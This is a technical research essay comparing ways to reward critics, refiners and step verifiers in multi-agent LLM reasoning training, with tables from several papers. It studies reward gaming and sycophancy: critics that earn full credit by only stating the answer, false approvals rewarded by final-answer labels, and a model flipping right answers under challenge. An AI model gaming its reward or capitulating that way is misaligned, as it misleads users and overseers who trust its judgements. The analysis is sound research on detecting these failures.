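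Robust DPO has the opposite weakness. Its loss on a single pair falls without limit as the margin grows, so a model that memorises its data would move further towards a reversed pair than under ordinary DPO. The film-review test also suits the method unusually well, because the flips were random and equally likely for every pair, and the method used a suitable flip rate. Developers normally have to choose the rate by trying several on held-out data.

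MALT is far more likely to reverse a pair whose true values are similar. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests with this kind of noise and describes it as more realistic than uniform noise for human preferences too. Newer methods therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho et al., 2026) infers it from the model's own margin during training. With 20% of the labels flipped, its average estimate was 47% for flipped pairs and 20% for the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unflipped pair about 73% of the time. These estimates are useful for reducing the weight of doubtful pairs, but too inaccurate to identify the flipped ones reliably.

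According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the theory behind such methods gives guarantees about the trained model or the optimisation, but not about which pairs have flipped labels. The paper also notes that collecting more preference data doesn't reduce the share of wrong labels. In a pipeline like MALT, sampling more revisions per critique would lower the error rate, but adding more questions would leave it unchanged.

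MALT has the number of correct revisions behind each label, information that human preference data usually lacks. Xie and colleagues use similar information, how often their search visited each step, to set a separate flip rate for each pair in conservative DPO. If the search visited the better step six times and the worse one twice, the rate is 2/8, or 25%. Their main ablations vary other parts of the method, so it is unclear how much this helps.

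For MALT, one could use the grades to calculate the chance that a pair is reversed. If every true value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the chance is 24% when one member of the pair has two correct revisions out of three and the other has one. It falls to 7% for three against one, and to 1.4% for three against none. Using these rates in the loss would require no extra sampling and would stop DPO from treating a narrow win as certain.

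## Does a correct final answer show that the critique was good?

Suppose the generator answers 3 cans to the question about Billy's sodas, and the critic approves the answer. The refiner ignores the approval, counts the siblings again and gets the correct answer, 2. If it does this in two of three revisions, the critique has a value of 2/3, so MALT labels it good and SFT trains the critic to imitate it. More sampling can correct a label that is wrong by chance, but it won't correct this one if the refiner can solve the problem two times out of three by itself. Even a thousand revisions would then give a value of about 2/3.

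With this label, a critique can pass because the refiner fixed the answer without its help. The label also mixes two qualities of a critic. *Discriminability* is how accurately a critic tells correct answers from incorrect ones. *Helpfulness* is how much a critique raises the chance that the revised answer is correct. The critique that approved the 3 cans passed even though its verdict was wrong and it didn't help the refiner.

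### What comparing siblings controls for

Let *b* be the refiner's chance of success on a given answer with no critique, and let *e*(*c*) be the change that critique *c* makes to that chance. The critique's true value is then *b* + *e*(*c*), and for two critiques of the same answer

$$V(c_1) - V(c_2) = e(c_1) - e(c_2)$$

The difficulty of the question, the quality of the first answer and the refiner's unaided skill are all part of *b*, which cancels. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives the conditions under which such a comparison measures a causal effect. Both alternatives must start from the same state and then go through the same downstream model, scoring rule and random process. MALT's tree meets these conditions because the same untrained refiner revises the same answer after each critique.

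The result holds only for the refiner used. A strong refiner may need only a hint, while a weak one may need the whole calculation, so changing the refiner could reverse the ranking of the same two critiques.

MALT also doesn't use the difference directly. It compares each value with 0.5, so the label depends on *b* again. Suppose the refiner would succeed 70% of the time unaided, a false approval lowers this to 60%, and a sound critique raises it to 90%. With exact values, MALT would label both critiques good, so they would form no pair and the critic would learn to imitate both. On a harder question where the refiner succeeds 10% of the time unaided, a sound critique might raise this to 40%. MALT would label that critique bad, even though it quadrupled the chance of success.

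With three revisions, two equally useless sibling critiques can still score differently by chance. A sibling comparison also gives full credit to a critique that consists only of "The answer is 2". This critique does cause the refiner to succeed, because the refiner copies the correct number every time, but the critic has solved the problem without finding the error. Such a critic helps only when its own solution is correct, and when its number is wrong, the refiner has no argument to check.

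### Why imitating successful critiques is worse

SFT on every well-scored critique lacks even the control that sibling critiques provide, because it never trains the model to prefer one critique of an answer over another. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a critic writes 100 critiques of wrong answers, of which 90 approve the answer and 10 reject it, and the refiner succeeds 30% of the time after an approval and 60% after a rejection.

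With three revisions each, an approval gets a good label 21.6% of the time and a rejection 64.8% of the time. The SFT data then contains about 19 approvals and 6 rejections. Rejecting a wrong answer doubles the chance that a revision succeeds, but the critic is trained on three times as many examples of approving one. In preference pairs that match an approval with a rejection of the same answer, however, the rejection is preferred nearly seven times as often as the approval.

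Records of successful runs may not even show whether a type of critique helps or harms. Zhang proves this with a small example, adapted here to critics. Suppose every recorded run ended correctly, half after an approval and half after a rejection. In one case, the rejected answers would have stayed wrong if the critic had approved them, and the approved answers would have come out right either way, so rejection raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. In another case, the approved answers would have failed if the critic had rejected them, and the rejected answers would have come out right either way, so rejection lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points. Both cases produce the same records.

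*Critique-RL* includes two critics trained to imitate critiques that preceded correct revisions. One had a single round of supervised fine-tuning, and the other had repeated rounds on its own critiques. Both critics improved Qwen2.5-7B's scores on MATH and GSM8K. But on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, its score fell from 63.4% with no critic to 59.5% with the first critic and 57.9% with the second.

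### Three rewards based on the revised answer

The main subject of *Critique-RL* is what happens when reinforcement learning trains a critic on the result of the revision. As in ACC-Collab, an actor writes the first answer and revises it. The team fine-tuned the actor to solve problems and follow critiques, then kept it fixed, so that only the critic changed. They first tested three rewards on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B. The rewards depend only on whether the first and revised answers match the answer key:

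| First answer → revised answer | Revised answer correct | Change in correctness | Correction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three rewards produced a satisfactory critic. With the first two, the critic became too conservative. The actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected hardly any more wrong answers. With the correction bonus, the critic became too aggressive. The actor corrected more wrong answers, but the number of right answers it spoiled did not fall. In each case, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

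Unsurprisingly, the first two rewards failed in the same way. The second is the first minus the correctness of the original answer, so the program subtracts the same number from the reward of every critique of that answer, 0 if the answer was wrong and 1 if it was right. This can't change the critiques' ranking or the average update in reinforcement learning. Comparing critiques of the same answer already controls for the answer's quality, so the subtraction adds no further control.

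The correction bonus also leaves the ranking unchanged, but it changes how much each comparison counts, because success earns 1 when the original answer was wrong and only 0.2 when it was right.

*Critique-RL* suggests that all three rewards fail because they depend on the actor's answers and neglect the critic's verdict. A worked example offers one mechanism. Suppose the actor's chance of finishing correctly is:

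| | After approval | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 95% | 60% |
| First answer wrong | 10% | 30% |

When the reward is the correctness of the revision, criticising a wrong answer gains 0.2 on average and criticising a right one loses 0.35. A critic that can't tell whether an answer is right therefore earns more by approving it whenever its chance of being right is above 36%. With the correction bonus, the loss shrinks to a fifth, or 0.07, and criticising earns more until that chance reaches 74%. Adding the bonus therefore changes what the uncertain critic learns to do, from approving most answers to criticising most of them.

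Better discriminability would earn more under either reward, but the signal for learning it is weak. In this example, a correct verdict on a wrong answer raises the average reward by 0.2, which is hard to detect because the revisions vary randomly. If the verdict itself were rewarded, a correct one would raise the reward by 1 every time.

### Rewarding the verdict first

The remedy in *Critique-RL* has two stages. Stage I rewards the critic with 1 if its verdict on the first answer matches the answer key and 0 if not. It needs no revisions. Stage II rewards

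$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

where *r*_refine is 1 if the revised answer is correct and *r*_verdict is the reward from Stage I. Each stage also penalises the critic for moving too far from the model it started from. The weight β₁ is 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in the appendix, which reports that the results aren't sensitive to it.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after revision, with the accuracy of the critic's verdicts in brackets. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that train critics on the revised answer alone.

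| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| SFT | 51.8 (67.6) | 78.8 (79.4) | 59.5 (68.7) |
| Retroformer | 52.3 (68.0) | 80.8 (77.1) | 63.4 (70.6) |
| CTRL | 53.9 (71.4) | 81.4 (83.4) | 65.0 (71.7) |
| Two-stage | 58.4 (85.2) | 87.7 (90.4) | 65.8 (78.1) |

The paper reports average gains of 9.02 percentage points on these three tasks and 5.70 on two tasks outside the training data. Both gains are measured against using no critic, so they include the benefit of a second attempt. Over CTRL, the average gain is 3.9 points on the three training tasks and about 2.5 on the other two. Of those two, the gain is 4.6 points on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and 0.3 on TheoremQA, which covers university-level science and mathematics.

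A critic also takes extra computation, but the method still scored higher than an actor the team trained directly by reinforcement learning without a critic. That actor scored 49.8% on MATH with one answer and 56.8% with a vote over twelve answers. One pass of answer, critique and revision with the two-stage critic scored 58.4%.

The ablations use the smaller Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
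|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage II only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both, no verdict terms in Stage II | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Both, change in correctness in Stage II | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Both, correction bonus in Stage II | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |
| Both, as proposed | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

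The version that rewards the change in correctness should have the same average update as the proposed version, but it scores 2.8 points lower on AQuA. Differences of two or three points on AQuA could therefore be chance. On MATH, which has a much larger test set, the two versions differ by only 0.4 points.

The MATH results suggest that including a verdict reward matters more than training on it in a separate stage. Stage II alone, which combines both rewards from the start, scored only one point below the full method. Stage I alone raised verdict accuracy by 12 points over SFT, but raised accuracy after revision by only 1.7 points. CTRL's gain after revision was slightly larger, even though its verdicts were much less accurate. When a verdict correctly marks an answer as wrong, the actor still has to find the mistake.

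Running both stages a second time raised accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 51.0%, and verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 86.5%.

### When better verdicts hardly matter

One result in the appendix resembles the false approval of Billy's 3 cans, but across a whole benchmark. The team paired a trained 7-billion-parameter critic with a stronger actor, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On TheoremQA, 21.6% of the actor's first answers were right. Only 24.4% of the SFT critic's verdicts were right, so at least 54 of every 100 answers were wrong and the critic failed to reject them. The actor's accuracy still rose to 29.8% after revision.

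The two-stage critic gave correct verdicts 51.1% of the time, more than twice as often as the other critic, and accuracy after revision rose to 30.4%. With both critics, most of the improvement probably came from giving a capable actor a second attempt. Someone who looked only at the final answers would have rated the two critics about equal.

When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the actor, better verdicts again improved accuracy after revision only slightly. On MATH500, replacing the SFT critic with the two-stage critic raised verdict accuracy from 80.2% to 89.2%, and accuracy after revision from 79.2% to 80.3%. MALT's critic was the same size as its refiner, so its setting is closer to the main experiments, where the verdict reward helped more. But those experiments used online reinforcement learning and a different model family, so we can only infer that MALT's critic would also benefit from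 that reward.

### Crediting a revision only after a correct verdict

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards both the verdict and the revision, but combines the rewards differently. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1. If the first answer was wrong and the critic judged it wrong, the revision reward is the fraction of several revised answers that are correct. Otherwise, the revision reward is 0. Approving Billy's 3 cans would therefore get no reward, however well the refiner did afterwards.

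Tang and colleagues started with a critic fine-tuned on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, filtered for correct verdicts. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on AIME 2025 problems, fine-tuning raised verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision was 15.0%, compared with 14.4% with no critique. They conclude that such critics reach correct verdicts through superficial reasoning and give vague advice.

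The verdict figure may overstate the critic's skill, though. Since 85.6% of the model's answers were wrong, a critic that rejected every answer would score about that much if the test kept the answers in their natural proportions. The other model tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, provides better evidence because about half its answers were right. For that model, SFT raised verdict accuracy from 71.5% to 78.9%, while accuracy after revision fell slightly, from 52.1% to 51.4%.

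They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, first with the verdict reward alone and then with both. The table shows accuracy after revision.

| Critic | Qwen, AIME 2025 | Qwen, AIME 2024 | Qwen, Olympiad | R1, AIME 2025 | R1, AIME 2024 | R1, Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 73.5 | 80.4 |
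| Then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 72.8 | 80.3 |

The verdict reward alone helped both models, whereas in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, rewarding verdicts improved revisions only marginally. Adding the revision reward gained another 3.6 points on average with Qwen, but almost nothing with the R1 model. The R1 model reasons at length before it answers, so it may be able to find the mistake from the verdict alone. The last row also includes extra training, which may account for part of the gain.

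The reward doesn't prevent a critic from just giving the answer. Tang and colleagues remove critiques that might leak the solution from the SFT data, and they show the refiner only the critic's suggestions, not its reasoning. But a suggestion that contains the right number would still earn the full reward during reinforcement learning.

### Varying the critic's reward on web pages

The most direct comparison of critic rewards comes from outside mathematics. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one Qwen3.5-9B model as generator, critic and refiner for interactive web pages. A browser runs tests on each page, and the test results replace the answer key. The critic reads the code without seeing the tests and judges, for each requirement, whether the page meets it.

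Discriminability here is the share of failed requirements that the critic identifies as failed, plus the share of satisfied requirements that it identifies as satisfied, minus 1. A critic that approves or rejects everything scores 0, which avoids the problem with the AIME verdicts. Helpfulness is the average test score of three revised pages minus the draft's score. Each draft receives three critiques, so subtracting its score again doesn't change their ranking.

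Meng and colleagues trained the model with four versions of the critic's reward and without a critic. The scores are for the draft and then the revised page.

| Reward for the critic | WebRISE | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, refiner only | 35.6 → 40.0 | 22.6 → 26.7 |
| Discriminability | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Helpfulness | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
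| Discriminability first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

The staged reward produced the best pages on both tests, which supports the order used in *Critique-RL*. On WebRISE, the model whose critic was trained only on helpfulness produced worse revised pages than the model with no critic.

However, the revised pages' scores don't isolate the critic's effect, because all three roles share the same parameters and changing the critic's reward also changes the drafts. On WebGen-Bench, revision added 11.9 points with the helpfulness reward but only 4.7 with the staged reward. On WebRISE, revision added the most, 4.4 points, with no critic. Much of the staged version's lead therefore comes from better drafts. Practice at diagnosing faults may have helped the model avoid them, as Chen and colleagues found for mathematics, but the results can't show that the staged critic writes better critiques.

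Meng and colleagues also adapted the two-stage method with a fixed actor to web pages. On WebRISE, the method scored 33.8, compared with 32.8 for the untrained model running the same loop, but on WebGen-Bench it scored lower than the untrained model, 28.5 to 31.1. So the method's advantage in mathematics didn't carry over reliably.

Their printed cases show that the accuracy of a critique's verdict doesn't determine whether the revision passes. On one page, the critic wrongly reported that message selection was broken, but the refiner made a harmless edit and every relevant test still passed. On another, two critiques gave identical verdicts, with a discriminability of 0.75 each, but only one located the fault that disabled a petition's signing button, and only the revision based on that critique passed. On a third, the critique recommended adding a specific missing line of code. One revision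 left the line out and failed, while another based on the same critique added it and passed. No single score would sort these cases correctly, because the error was in the verdict in the first case, the advice in the second and the refiner's revision in the third.

### Training the model that receives the critique

A refiner that abandons correct answers under criticism also distorts the critic's labels. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) trains the model that responds to criticism. The model answers a science question, receives a stock message, and answers again. The message challenges the first answer, supports it, or neutrally asks the model to check it. It contains no information about the problem, so the model has to rely on its own reasoning.

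The reward sorts each exchange into four outcome classes:

| Outcome | First answer → second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | wrong → right | 1.0 |
| Robustness | right → right | 0.6 |
| Boundary | wrong → wrong | −0.1 |
| Sycophancy | right → wrong | −1.0 |

For a given first answer, these classes always rank a right second answer above a wrong one, just as final correctness alone would. If all four rewards had the same size, they would be 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Because the sizes differ, a right final answer earns 1.6 more than a wrong one if the first answer was right, but only 1.1 more if it was wrong. This reward therefore gives more weight to preserving right answers than to correcting wrong ones, whereas the correction bonus in *Critique-RL* does the opposite.

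On average over three benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B's second answer was correct 45.4% of the time before training and 45.0% after training on final correctness alone. Rewarding the four classes raised this to 50.1%, and adjusting the weights on the classes and on the second answer raised it to 53.0%. The full system reached 55.6%, but this last step added a separate model to write the final answer, which raised corrections from 8.1% to 13.5% of questions and harmful changes from 1.7% to 4.6%.

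Xu and colleagues also found that SFT tended to increase both corrections and harmful changes. It taught the model to change its answer more often, but not to recognise when a change was needed.

The training compares exchanges that start from different first answers to the same question, so it doesn't control for the first answer. In a group with one correction and three preserved right answers, the average reward is 0.7. The three preserved answers then count as worse than average, even though preserving a right answer is the best possible outcome. This should mostly even out over many groups, but comparing second answers to the same first answer would avoid it.

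### Removing one model

Another way to assign credit is to run the system without one of its models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a pair in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is

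$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

If the Solver succeeds either way, the credit is 0, and if it succeeds only without the Thinker, the credit is negative. The same method can be applied to a critic by having the refiner revise the answer without a critique, which estimates *b*. In Billy's case, the value of the false approval and *b* are both 2/3, so the critique's credit would be 0.

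Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo result doesn't change the average update for the Thinker, because that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. For the same reason, it can't change how runs for the same question rank on average. The subtraction can reduce noise, but the proof of this is only relative to subtracting nothing, and in most of the experiments GRPO already subtracts the average over the runs for each question. Each run also gets its own independent solo result, which adds noise to the comparison between runs. If CCPO helps, the benefit may come partly from the Solver's reward, which combines its results with and without the Thinker.

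CCPO's measured benefit is small and uneven. With GRPO, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, it scored 10 points higher than the shared reward with Llama-3.1-8B but 12.5 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. With another optimiser, GSPO, it scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 with Olmo3-7B. Each result comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward.

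Removing the Thinker from the trained pairs lowered MATH500 accuracy by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. If critics contribute similarly little on most questions, then most of the critiques that a pipeline like MALT labels as good led to answers the refiner could have reached without a critique.

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) credit two models separately by letting one decline the other's work. A searcher collects documents, and a generator answers from them or abstains. The searcher earns a reward if the documents contain the answer and the generator doesn't abstain, even if the generator then answers wrongly. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly from sufficient documents or for abstaining when they are insufficient.

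With Qwen3-8B, this method, DAC, averaged 47.2% on seven question-answering benchmarks. Rewarding the searcher for the correctness of the final answer lowered the average by 1.6 points, and rewarding it only for finding sufficient documents lowered it by 2.2. This resembles the results for critics, where neither the verdict nor the final result was enough alone. Without training examples that mixed irrelevant documents into sufficient ones, the generator abstained too often and the average fell by 2.6 points.

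### Which remedies work with fixed preference pairs?

All of these methods except the imitation baselines use online reinforcement learning, where a reward can take any value. A DPO pair records only which of two critiques is better, so a remedy must change which critique is preferred, which pairs are chosen or how much weight each pair gets. None of the papers tests its remedy with DPO pairs. The table shows how each remedy could be applied to MALT's tree.

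| Remedy | Can it reorder critiques of one answer? | Extra outputs per question | Use with fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in correctness | no | 0 | none |
| Verdict bonus, from *Critique-RL* | yes | 0 | add it to each critique's value before pairing |
| Revision credit only after a correct verdict, from Tang and colleagues | yes | 0 | give false approvals a score of 0 |
| Four outcome classes, from Xu and colleagues | no | 0 | weight pairs by whether the first answer was right |
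| Result without the critic, from Li and colleagues | no | 9 | filter SFT data and replace the 0.5 threshold |
| Option to decline, from Park and colleagues | yes | 0 | give critiques no credit if the refiner declines them |

The verdict remedies are the easiest to adopt. The answer key already shows whether the first answer is correct, so the critic only has to end each critique with a verdict that a program can read. The size of the bonus matters because values from three revisions differ in steps of 1/3. A bonus of 0.2 can break a tie but can't overturn a difference of one revision, while a bonus of 0.9 can overturn a difference of two. Developers could also reproduce the two stages with two rounds of DPO, first on pairs with different verdicts and then on pairs ranked by the combined score.

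Tang and colleagues use a stricter rule. Suppose the three critiques of Billy's answer have values of 2/3, 2/3 and 1, and the second is the false approval. MALT labels all three good, so it gets no pairs. Under their rule, the false approval scores 0 and the two sound critiques still count as good, so the question yields two pairs that both train the critic to reject the wrong answer.

Estimating how often the refiner succeeds without a critique would take three more revisions for each of the three answers, raising the number of outputs per question from 39 to 48. This baseline wouldn't change the ranking of critiques of the same answer, but it would help most in choosing critiques for SFT, where MALT is weakest. A critique would qualify only if the refiner did better with it than without it, however easy or hard the question. Three revisions would give only a rough estimate of the refiner's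 success without a critique. An empty critique is also an unusual input, so a neutral request to check the answer might be a fairer baseline.

The one comparison involving DPO shows why the rule for ordering pairs matters. *Critique-RL* tested SuperCorrect, an earlier method that marks a stronger model's output as better and the student's as worse. With Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, SuperCorrect reached 72.8% accuracy after revision, slightly above two other refinement methods, but its verdicts were right only 62.2% of the time, compared with about 75% for the other two. The paper attributes this to the student's output on such easy problems often being no worse than the stronger model's, so many pairs teach a false preference.

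A critique that correctly rejects the answer of 3 cans and then only states 2 would get full marks under every verdict rule in the table. A developer could remove any proposed final answer from the critique before the refiner reads it, then measure how much the rest helps the refiner. This would favour critiques that explain the mistake over those that only give a new answer, though a critic could still write out nearly the whole calculation.

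## Does a verifier trained on final answers learn to judge reasoning?

Suppose the generator gets Billy's problem right by luck. It treats "twice as many brothers" as three times as many and counts 6 brothers. Then it leaves out the 2 sisters, divides 12 by 6 and answers 2 cans. The mistakes cancel out, so the final-answer label is 1. A critic that rejects this solution because of the miscounted brothers has found a real error, but *Critique-RL* would give it a verdict reward of 0 because the final answer matches the answer key.

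A label on part of a solution can record either whether the step is valid, given the problem and the earlier steps, or whether the solution is likely to end correctly from there. The step that counts 6 brothers is invalid, yet a model that continues from it may well reach the correct answer, 2. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats validity as a judgement about the existing steps and the chance of success as a forecast, and notes that the two "could be orthogonal". That probably overstates their independence, since a mistake usually makes a right answer less likely.

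### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

Most of the evidence comes from process reward models, the scoring verifiers that rate each step. Human marks on steps are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, derived step labels from the answer key. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. As in He and colleagues' trees of reasoning steps, a model, here called the completer, finishes the solution *N* times from that step. If *k* of the *N* final answers match the key, the step can get a soft or a hard label:

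$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

The Math-Shepherd training set has about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Each step has eight completions and gets a positive hard label if at least one of them reaches the correct answer. The procedure resembles MALT's tree, with completions in place of revisions, but MALT requires a majority to succeed.

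These labels make two systematic errors when they stand in for validity:

- A wrong step gets credit if the completer repairs it later, or makes a second mistake that cancels it.
- A right step gets the blame if the completer fails later, which happens most on hard problems.

Extra sampling removes chance error, but it can't distinguish a wrong step that the completer occasionally repairs from a right step in a very hard problem if the completer succeeds equally often from both. Let *p* be the completer's chance of success from a given step. With *N* completions, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 0.1 for both steps, each gets the label 1 in 57% of cases with eight completions and in 81% with sixteen. The probability depends only on *p* and *N*, so it is the same for both steps however many completions are sampled.

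Wang and colleagues checked the labels by marking 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions per step, 86% of the hard labels were correct, but accuracy fell when they sampled more completions. They attributed this to false positives, which the formula makes more likely as completions increase, because a wrong step is labelled correct if even one completion happens to reach the right answer. Soft labels moved closer to the human marks as the number of completions grew, although verifiers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

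The verifier chose correct answers more often than majority voting did. When selecting from 256 solutions by a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it scored 93.3% on GSM8K and 47.0% on MATH500, compared with 88.2% and 45.4% for voting. It also beat a verifier trained on the human marks from Lightman and colleagues on MATH. But all these results measure only whether the final answer is right, so they don't establish whether the verifier recognises a wrong step.

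### A test with expert marks on the steps

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, provide a more direct test. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. A verifier has to do the same. Its score on each dataset is

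$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{correct}}}$$

where *a*_flawed is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error, and *a*_correct is the share of correct solutions that it passes. A verifier that approves everything scores 0.

The expert marks also show how common it is for a solution to reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, the problem Cobbe and colleagues warned about. Among solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The generators were open models from 2024 or earlier, some of them very small, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts couldn't agree, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. But the rate rose with difficulty for every generator tested.

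### One base model, three sources of labels

The most informative experiment comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained several verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on different sets of labels. One set came from sampling eight completions per step. For another, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each step of the same 860,000 solutions. The team also trained one verifier on human labels from Lightman and colleagues and another on the published Math-Shepherd data.

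They tested each verifier on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Examples | Best of 8 | ProcessBench average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
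| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Humans | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

If the Math-Shepherd data is excluded, the two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. The verifier trained on human labels was the best at judging steps, with less than a third as many training examples, but the worst at choosing answers. The verifier trained on labels from sampled completions was the best at choosing answers and the worst at judging steps.

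On GSM8K, however, the verifier trained on sampled completions was also the best at finding errors. Solutions with correct answers rarely contain wrong steps on that dataset, and the completer rarely fails when it continues from a correct step, so a step's validity mostly matches its chance of leading to a correct answer. The two diverge on the olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, this verifier found 12.1% of the first errors and passed only 54.4% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on human labels found 29.8% and passed 86.3%. This is what one would expect from a verifier that has learned both kinds of mistake in its labels, which mark some wrong steps as correct and some correct steps as wrong.

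There is good evidence that verifiers trained on sampled-completion labels are worse at judging steps, but only weak evidence that they are better at choosing answers. They trail by 16.4 points on ProcessBench. Their lead in choosing answers is 1.0 point, and more than two thirds of it comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. None of the verifiers compared beat majority voting over the eight answers, which scored 66.2.

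The comparison with the judge model is the cleanest, because both sets of labels cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different ones.

### Why poor judgement costs so little when choosing answers

A verifier that judges reasoning better can get a worse test result, because the test counts only the final answer. Suppose the solution with 6 brothers is among eight solutions to Billy's problem. A verifier that notices the error gives it a low score, and may then choose a solution with a less obvious mistake and a wrong answer. A verifier that misses the error is not penalised for it.

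ProcessBench has 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the first error in 19 of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 174. Zhang and colleagues report 3.8% and 38.2% because they average over the four datasets, which gives the 7 cases from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. On the same cases, the verifiers trained on the team's own completions, judge labels and human labels again rank in the reverse of their order in best-of-eight selection. Human labels do not solve the problem either, since the verifier trained on them still missed two thirds of the errors.

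Some process reward models also behave as if they mainly rated the final answer. Four published models, including Math-Shepherd's, gave the lowest step score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Labelling steps by sampling completions encourages this, because nothing is left to complete after the last step, so its label is the final-answer label.

The difference in meaning affects how developers should combine the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is valid. If each score is a chance of success, the product counts the same uncertainty more than once. For example, if success is 90% likely from each of three steps, their combined score is 0.73. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked best for verifiers trained on sampled completions, while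 the product or the minimum worked better with human or judge labels. The table above uses the product, so it may understate how well a verifier trained on sampled completions can choose answers.

The team also tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model, which is built to rate whole solutions. They had it rate each solution up to the end of each step. It scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, close to the 40.1 from sampled completions. The model is about ten times larger than the other verifiers, so the comparison isn't equal, but the result suggests that a verifier can learn something about steps without any step labels.

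### How many successes should a good label require?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold for accepting a step, using 3 million examples. The rules ranged from accepting a step if any of eight completions succeeded to much stricter requirements. Both test scores fell as the threshold rose. The researchers recommend rejecting a step only if all eight completions fail.

MALT's threshold of 0.5 is much stricter, but this result doesn't show that it is wrong. When judging whether the steps so far are valid, a single success is some evidence that they haven't ruled out the right answer, whereas seven failures may only mean that the rest of the problem is hard. MALT's labels are meant to measure how often a critique leads to a correct revision, so the frequency matters. If the refiner succeeds 20% of the time regardless of the critique, accepting any success among three revisions would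 label a useless critique good in 49% of cases, compared with 10% under MALT's rule.

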